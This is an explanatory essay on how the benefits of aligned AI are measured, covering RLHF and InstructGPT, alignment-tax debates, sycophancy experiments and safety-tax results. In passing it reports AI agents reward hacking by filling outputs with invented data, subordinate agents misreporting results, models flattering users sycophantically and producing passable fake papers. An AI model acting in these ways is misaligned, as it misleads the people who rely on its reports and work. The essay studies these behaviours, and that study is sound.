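# The economic and scientific benefits of aligned AI systems, and the evidence for them

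## What is claimed when aligned AI is said to bring benefits

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the writing about it concerns harm, such as systems that deceive their users or escape human control, but some concerns the benefits of alignment. If a system reliably follows its user's intentions, a firm or laboratory can give it more work and spend less time checking the results, which makes the system more valuable. Developers make this claim about their products, and researchers make it when arguing that safety work and economic progress need not compete.

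People easily confuse this claim with the broader one that AI is useful. Even a sound finding that a company's staff finish reports faster with an AI assistant doesn't show how much the assistant's alignment contributed. A less aligned assistant with the same abilities might have saved just as much time, or it might have wasted more time than it saved.

### An analysis handed to an agent

For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue. Each worked on their own data with Claude Science, a scientific analysis workbench from the AI company Anthropic. One participant, a doctoral researcher called U1 in the paper, asked the system to remove background signal from a tissue image, a routine preprocessing step. The system returned the processed image but kept running. U1 could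 not tell what it was still doing and decided to stop it. U1 then asked for an explanation of some command-line notation and looked through the files and logs. After opening the data in napari, a widely used image viewer, U1 concluded that the system had removed the background correctly.

U1 got a correct image from a request in ordinary language, but had to put effort into checking it. The other participants had similar sessions. They valued the help with plotting and finding cells of interest, and some got analyses they could not have done alone. But all ten inspected images to assess the work, and eight had trouble following what the system was doing while it ran. One participant got a working interactive view of the data only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

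The session alone cannot show how much of U1's gain came from alignment, because it contains one system and nothing to compare it with.

### How developers make an agent

Systems like this one run on a language model, which developers train in stages. During pre-training, they feed the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. After this stage, the model can continue a text, but its training has not yet rewarded it for carrying out a request.

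Post-training covers everything after that. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training. This makes it harder to tell which benefits come from alignment, because the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions also makes it more able, and no single part of training can be identified as the alignment.

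An agent is a model that developers have given software tools to run code, open files or browse the web. It works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. U1's request started such a loop.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task it is meant to measure. *PRBench* (2026), a set of test tasks in which agents try to reproduce published physics papers, gives a clear example. An agent writes plausible simulation code, runs into errors or slow performance, and then fills output files in the required format with invented data. In one task, the agent's implementation looked complete, but several key figures were off by orders of magnitude.

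*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found no significant reward hacking in two research case studies. The agents started with marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents misreported or invented results five times, but the supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every instance. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, but the paper reserves the term for work that deceives the verifier into giving a high score.

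### Aligned with whom

Researchers have no agreed definition of alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. The definition that works best for studying benefits is that an aligned system reliably does what its operator and users intend, within the limits that the wider society needs.

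The two halves match a distinction that the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit draw in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on anyone else. A system is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. The difference lies in externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction.

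Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what they want, when they convey it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. U1 might have misjudged which signal counted as background, described it badly, or made a clear request and received an image that did not match it. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the data, but the software infers race from names and addresses. Direct alignment failed because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and carries on after learning that it is increasing political polarisation, so his system does exactly what he wants but harms other people.

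In science, a model can also help its user while harming others. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) reported tests of how often language models produce content that a user could pass off as genuine research. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and xAI's Grok-3 more than 30%. The more compliant model is more useful to someone who wants a fake paper, and a study that counts finished manuscripts would record a gain in productivity. But the fake paper harms reviewers and researchers who pool its data with real results.

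Externalities can also be positive. Korinek and Balwit point out that a tool for scientific discovery may bring society far more value than its developer earns from it. On their account, social alignment allows for some people to lose, and a system that creates a great deal of value while displacing some jobs may well be worth having. Because people disagree about much of what society should want, they use a modest, workable standard under which a system violates social alignment when it makes choices that society would generally agree to reject.

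Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which distinguishes it from inability. By this definition, an agent is misaligned if it invents a figure it could have computed, but not if it fails to find cell boundaries because it lacks the capability.

Many real errors are hard to classify as either carelessness or misalignment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that AI agents had written on open research problems. Only 21 of the papers had passed an integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims by hand and found that roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's own files, but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. However these errors are classified, the reader has a wrong number and spends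 the same effort catching it. But anyone who counts them as misalignment will attribute a larger share of AI's value to alignment.

### Three counterfactuals

A benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which economists call the counterfactual. U1's analysis has at least three counterfactuals. Suppose the job takes ten hours by hand and four with the agent (two to instruct it and two to check its work).

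| What the laboratory would otherwise have had | Hours per analysis | Benefit of the present agent |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 6 hours saved |
| An equally capable, less aligned agent, which needs 6 hours of checking | 8 | 4 hours saved |
| A safer agent that arrives six months later | 10 until then, 3 afterwards | 6 hours saved per analysis for six months, then 1 hour lost on each |

Most published studies compare work done with AI to work done without it. In *Vibe physics* (2026), for example, the physicist Matthew Schwartz reported that supervising Claude through a theoretical calculation produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. It is difficult to count the same work on both sides of such a comparison. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that a typical analysis in that field takes years, but its agents' analyses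 are demonstrations, which experts would still have to validate before anyone could treat them as scientific results. A conventional analysis has already been through that scrutiny when it is published.

The claim that alignment brings benefits requires a comparison with **an equally capable but less aligned AI**. In the table, alignment accounts for four of the six hours saved, and capability alone for two. If the less aligned agent's errors had instead pushed the job to twelve hours, capability alone would have contributed minus two hours and alignment eight, for the same total of six. Alignment can therefore account for more than the whole measured benefit of AI, or for none of it if the less aligned agent would have done the job just as well.

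Measuring the split would require running two systems with equal abilities and different dispositions on the same work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) came close. The study gave agents running on one model the same data and question, and changed only a short paragraph stating what the agent believed. One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. Agents with a pro-immigration paragraph tended to find positive effects and those with an anti-immigration paragraph negative ones, even after the experimenters shuffled the data to break any real connection. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Across all four questions in the study, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors, and 78% of a sample of 40 reports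 passed review by a majority of human reviewers.

A study that timed these agents against a human analyst would find the same very large time saving for both groups, although they reached opposite answers. This is good evidence that comparing AI with no AI can miss what matters. It does not measure the value of alignment, because Miao and colleagues steered the agents with instructions and did not compare a well-trained model with a badly trained one. An operator who wanted a slanted answer would also have been delighted with the result, so the failure is partly social.

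Product studies rarely isolate what each safeguard contributes. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes an agent system that completes an automated discovery run in 6 to 8.5 hours. Reviewers raised fewer safety complaints about it than about rival systems. Its layers of validation may explain the difference, but the study did not measure the effect of each safeguard separately.

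**A safer AI that arrives later.** Here the alternative is to wait. If the imaginary laboratory runs one analysis a month, it gives up 36 hours of savings during the six-month delay and gains one hour a month afterwards. It therefore breaks even three years after the safer agent arrives. In practice it would use the present agent now and switch later. Waiting makes sense only if early use does damage that switching cannot undo. U1 could discard a bad image and start again, but physicists cannot always do so. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that some steps in an analysis are irreversible and that an error there can invalidate months of work. One such step is unblinding, when researchers first look at the result they have deliberately hidden from themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for whole societies, in which policymakers may entrench measures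 that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI system, so apart from chance, the two groups differ only in access to it. Bengio and colleagues use the name "uplift study" for any systematic comparison of people with an AI system against a baseline such as ordinary internet access. The result is relative to the baseline the researchers chose. A trial that compares an AI system with no AI cannot isolate the effect of alignment. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of a model that differ only in alignment training.

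Surveys are cheaper and reach many more people, but they record what people believe about their own work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of software developers who thought AI was making them more productive when it had slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. Surveys can still show who uses AI and what annoys them about it.

Usage logs avoid that problem because they record what people actually asked for. They don't record what people would have done without the system, or whether the answer was any good. They also contain little about tasks for which people rarely use AI, even where it could help. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot to estimate where current models could save substantial time, then compared the results with Anthropic's published usage figures. People were making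 little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Such estimates of potential are called exposure, and Wan and colleagues stress that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor lost jobs.

Publication counts can reveal a change in scientific output across thousands of researchers, but scientists who adopt AI early may already have been more productive, and false results count as much as true ones. The second weakness is growing more serious. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that AI agents can increase the supply of publishable claims faster than other scientists can verify them.

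Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are useful for the question of alignment because researchers can run two models on identical work. But models may have been trained on the test questions, and Bengio and colleagues report that results in controlled settings often overstate practical usefulness. Benchmarks also focus heavily on topics like mathematics and coding, which take up about 40% of benchmarking effort although the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs, according to figures that Wan and colleagues cite. Scores also depend on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI judge re-grade 30 of the agent-written papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge.

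Companies have data on their own systems that outsiders never see, so their reports are hard to dismiss but even harder to check. They also choose what to publish. Anthropic hosted Schwartz's account of his work with its model. His comparison of two weeks with the model to a year without it is his own estimate, since no second physicist did the calculation unaided. Schwartz was still candid about the model's faults, calling it impressively capable but sloppy and saying that his own expertise was essential for judging whether its work was accurate.

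## How training to follow instructions makes a model more useful

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wanted. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 model of this kind, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story prompts, perhaps because one writing exercise often follows another on web pages. A version of GPT-3 with further training wrote about the frog. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to a wide range of written requests.

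### The procedure, step by step

One of the paper's sample requests, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", can illustrate what each stage of the training does.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the career prompt, a labeller would write five sensible suggestions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations much as in pre-training, adjusting it until it gave such answers a high probability. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages of training start from the model it produces.

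Next, the labellers compared answers instead of writing them. The model produced between four and nine answers to a prompt and a labeller ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The gap between two scores stands for the chance that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other:

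$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here *r* is an answer's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If one list of career ideas scores 1.5 and another scores −0.5, the gap is 2 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring list is 88%. If the labeller chose the other list, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. The labellers' choices are noisy, since they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

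In the last stage, the model answers prompts without any human involvement. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

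In this formula, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the model's answer. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, π₀(*y*|*x*) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. Training for the final version of the models also included some ordinary text prediction, which reduced the drop in their scores on standard benchmarks.

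The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, and it was trained on answers that resemble the starting model's. Suppose it wrongly gives a score of 3 to a gushing pep talk with no career ideas in it, and a score of 2 to a plain list of five ideas. Without the penalty, training would favour the pep talk, which is reward hacking. If β is 0.2 and the model has come to produce the pep talk a thousand times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 1000, or about 1.4, which reduces the pep talk's score to 1.6. If the model produces the list only twice as often as before, the penalty is about 0.1, so the list scores higher, at 1.9. A larger β protects more against errors in the reward model but also allows less improvement.

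### What InstructGPT added to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained models called InstructGPT in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same as GPT-3. The researchers tested the models on requests from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

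We learn more about alignment by comparing models of equal size, because their pre-training was identical. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers put carefully chosen worked examples before each request to GPT-3, so a skilled user could get some of the missing usefulness out of GPT-3 by prompting. This supports the view that RLHF mostly directed abilities the model already had, although it doesn't rule out that the model also learned something new. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

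The kind of instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to one of the resulting models 78% of the time and to the other 79% of the time. The public collections were weighted towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while more than half were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

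This training took far less computing than training GPT-3 itself, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% as much, and the supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

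The study leaves a gap in the evidence for economic benefit because it did not measure whether the models saved customers time or improved their work. It measured which answers labellers preferred, and the models had been trained to produce answers that labellers prefer. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, showed similar preferences, so the models had not simply learned the quirks of one group. But these labellers were also contractors judging answers to other people's requests.

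The gain was also mainly in direct alignment, which means serving the operator's goals. During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they followed harmful instructions.

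### Post-training since InstructGPT

Later methods simplified the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to a new language, describes several that do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which rests on a piece of algebra. For the model that maximises the objective above, the reward of an answer equals β times the log ratio in the penalty, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Developers can therefore put the log ratio in place of the score in the preference formula and train the model directly on the labellers' pairs:

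$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, doesn't even need pairs. It uses a simple judgement of whether a single answer is desirable.

The bigger change by 2026 is that developers base the reward on judgements by other AI models and automatic checks as well as human preferences. Automatic checks are much harder to sway with flattery than human labellers are. But they cover only what the developer thought to test, so a program can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted.

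OpenAI found in April 2025 that a reward taken straight from users can make a model worse. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made the model excessively sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when they were wrong. According to the company's explanation, recounted in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People rate an answer before they know whether it has served them well, so their ratings can mislead, even though in principle they should track what users want better than a contractor's guess does.

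### The case for a negative alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Some researchers argue that it can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system better at its work. AE Studio, a company that runs alignment research projects, made this case to American policymakers in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. Its main example is RLHF, which researchers developed to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading companies then adopted RLHF because it made their products much better at tasks and conversation. On this view, a firm that skipped alignment would fall behind its competitors.

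AE Studio adds ten studies in which a technique with some connection to safety also improved performance, but they vary a good deal as evidence. One describes a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more helpful, more honest and less harmful, which directly supports the argument. Another describes a way to search through candidate solutions to planning problems, which counts as alignment only if every gain in accuracy does. A third looks for ways to reduce the alignment tax, meaning the abilities that models lose in RLHF, so it assumes that this loss occurs. AE Studio accepts that some alignment techniques reduce performance more than they improve it.

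Critics object that usefulness and alignment are, in the case of RLHF, two measures of the same thing. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to follow them is bound to improve both. There would be a real trade-off if an untrained model wrote professional code with a deliberate, well-hidden security hole, while a trained one wrote clumsy code with no hole. A buyer would have to give up some quality to get safety. GPT-3 failed in a different way, mostly by missing the point of the request.

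I think a distinction helps here, between two uses of the argument.

Despite the objection, the argument still explains why today's products are valuable, because a customer gains from a model that follows instructions whether we call the improvement usefulness or alignment. It is much weaker as a forecast about advanced AI, because it doesn't cover a system that is highly capable and pursues the wrong goal. Critics also suspect that a model rewarded only for helpfulness would be at least as capable as one also rewarded for harmlessness. Proponents accept that the details of a technique can change its effects, and say they are looking for methods in which improvements in usefulness and alignment can't be separated.

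A more serious complaint is that RLHF may hide failures. Labellers can only penalise what they recognise as bad, so training removes the visible faults and may leave the others. The model then looks better aligned than it is, and people may stop looking for the remaining problems. Proponents agree that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't work for much more capable systems, but they point out that without it, current models would more readily explain how to build bombs or spread disinformation. That is a good reason to keep using RLHF, but it doesn't address the faults that labellers miss.

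Critics also distinguish between making AI more useful on average and making safe advanced AI easier to build relative to unsafe advanced AI. Alignment research might make every current product 10% more useful while a safe version of some future system still costs twice as much to build as a dangerous one. More useful products also attract investment, which could bring the dangerous system sooner. Proponents concede the distinction but reply that companies are racing to build more capable AI anyway, so the safety techniques most likely to spread are those that companies would adopt out of self-interest. This is a sensible reason to search for such techniques, but it is not yet known whether any exist for advanced systems.

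### Experiments that change the disposition and keep the model

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments comparing how equally able chatbots with different dispositions affect users. Nearly all of them study sycophancy. The researchers usually use the same model and change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message.

Bo and colleagues found the largest effect. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with the help of a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and did about equally well on computer science exam questions (82% and 80% at college level). With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the highly sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically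 indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. This gives some support to the worry about hidden failures, since a developer could not have used these students' ratings to identify the more helpful chatbot.

The study's design partly explains the size of the effect. Another model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, making it unusually easy for the less sycophantic one to correct them. The researchers also asked students to write down their theories before chatting, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved alike when users asked open-ended questions. Results varied widely from student to student.

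Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger experiment for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,510 participants and 30 kinds of decision, from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

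Some participants in the study had no chatbot, so the effect of using AI can be measured as well as the difference between the ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together by only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Errors are the better measure of value, because bringing choices together isn't a benefit in itself, but the evidence that the two chatbots differ on errors is less firm. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less, but the difference was not significant in every analysis. Participants who used it were still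 more certain of their answers than those who used the ordinary chatbot.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested a less sycophantic chatbot. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas, including an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The personas did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions but very differently when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. In one of two studies with human participants, 198 people used a persona's feedback to revise two emails, which an AI grader scored from 0 to 5.

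| Persona | Neutral knowledge questions | Accuracy under pressure | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline (no special instructions) | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The large gain in reliability made no significant difference to the quality of the final emails, probably because the task was easy. Someone complaining about the wrong headphones rarely holds a false belief that a chatbot needs to challenge, whereas Bo and colleagues chose novices and a task full of misconceptions. When they tested the two chatbots themselves, accuracy differed clearly on questions that contained a misconception but hardly at all on open-ended ones. If this explanation is right, a chatbot's resistance to flattery is most useful to people who start with false beliefs, and an average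 over all users will understate its value to them.

Users' opinions of the chatbots are harder to interpret. In Naveed and Fain's other study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the personas. They rated their satisfaction with the objective persona 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But the strongly sycophantic persona did no better than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. Current models may already flatter people about as much as people want. If so, training on user approval would make models neither much more sycophantic nor more accurate under pressure. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its honesty.

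Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to versions of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the sycophantic version made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Part of the difference may arise because the other version was told to disapprove. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by including a neutral version and giving every version the same instructions on tone. A study of finished work alone would not detect the effect described in the 2026 paper's title.

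There is less evidence on calibrated confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. In a preregistered test, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found current models overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that users who read a model's standard explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. Rewarding humility doesn't fix this. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed because they had told their labellers to reward humility.

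Better calibration may not be enough to change what people do, either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested how non-experts responded to a classifier, a simpler kind of AI that sorts cases into categories. People's decisions followed the classifier's predictions more closely only after the researchers both calibrated its stated probabilities and adjusted them for the way people misjudge probabilities. None of these three studies measured whether people do better work with a better-calibrated language model.

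## What alignment training and safeguards cost

OpenAI made several trade-offs to make InstructGPT useful. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led the company's safety team, sorted such trade-offs into three "alignment taxes". A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time the work takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pre-trained model to one aligned well enough to release.

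InstructGPT performed worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction into its training recovered most of the loss, but not all. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version without the text prediction, and labellers still clearly preferred it to GPT-3. This suggests that the lost performance was on tasks that mattered little to OpenAI's customers.

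Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That is well above the share for computing alone because it also covers researchers, labellers and writing training code. He expected most of this cost to stay the same for larger models. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code. He warned that the saving would not last if more capable models needed new alignment methods.

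Most researchers measure the performance tax as the score before alignment minus the score after it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ stands for the model's parameters before and after safety training. A model that falls from 60% to 54% has paid six points. If its score rises, the tax is negative, as some researchers claim for RLHF. The choice of definition matters, because Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count any improvement as a tax of zero, so a negative tax could never appear in their measure.

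Test scores are hard to convert into money, so Leike suggested measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to match its performance before alignment training. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the alignment tax is 100%.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Some of the largest recorded losses in performance from safety training are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions. The safety training consisted of five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The team used two such datasets. DirectRefusal put a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal,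 while SafeChain used long chains of reasoning.

The table shows the average score on three tests of mathematics and science and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
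| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but left it worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The reasoning results for two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models cover only the science test. DirectRefusal had a similar effect on them, lowering each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by one point and made it only slightly safer, and lowered the other's by eight points without making it any safer.

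The DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight chips, but it greatly reduced the model's performance. The procedure was deliberately simple, however, and a developer has no reason to finish training a commercial model with only a thousand examples of refusals. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of its R1 model, whose final training stage aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Their experiment is better evidence of how much careless safety training can reduce performance than of how much performance large companies' models typically lose.

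The measure of harm is also broad. Huang and colleagues' example of a question that a model should refuse is a request for the Spanish equivalent of the F-word. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still tried to answer but could no longer give the right word.

### Methods that shrink the tax

An older remedy is model merging, which averages a model's parameters from before and after alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging did best in an early comparison of remedies, though a slight performance loss remained. The survey defines the safety tax as performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". This makes the loss unavoidable by definition, but several methods published in 2026 have come close to removing it.

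One method changes the training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability because they train on refusals written in another model's style. Imitating unfamiliar text changes far more than the model's willingness to refuse. They had the model rephrase each safety example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the rest.

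They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Its average reasoning score was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 96.3% with the rewritten examples and to 99.5% with the originals. Rewriting therefore prevented most of the loss in reasoning score, but a loss of about nine points remained, as did losses of about 14 and 16 points with two other safety datasets.

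Safety training may not be special in this respect, because narrow training of any kind can damage abilities outside its subject. The reasoning training that produced s1.1-7B had already cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 57.4% to 28.7%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat the tax as this kind of forgetting and change the training step instead of the data. Each step of training moves the parameters a little in some direction. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which directions matter for general ability, and then removes those directions from the safety step:

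$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top} g)$$

Here *g* is the gradient, which sets the direction of the ordinary safety step. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions, each of length one, that matter for general ability. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, the safety step is (3, 4), and general ability depends only on the first parameter. The method takes the step (0, 4) instead. The important directions shift as the model changes, so the method has to recompute them every few steps.

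Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation.

| Test (score in %) | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
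| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The second row matters most for the economic value of alignment. Ordinary safety training made the model worse at doing what its user asked, which is also part of alignment. Projection recovered nearly all of that loss, though it did slightly worse than ordinary training on broad knowledge. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it recovered 14 of the 24 points lost in following instructions but lost about five points in resisting harmful requests.

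The method also lengthens training. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and fine-tuning with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, which resembles the InstructGPT remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Both methods lower the performance tax but raise the development tax.

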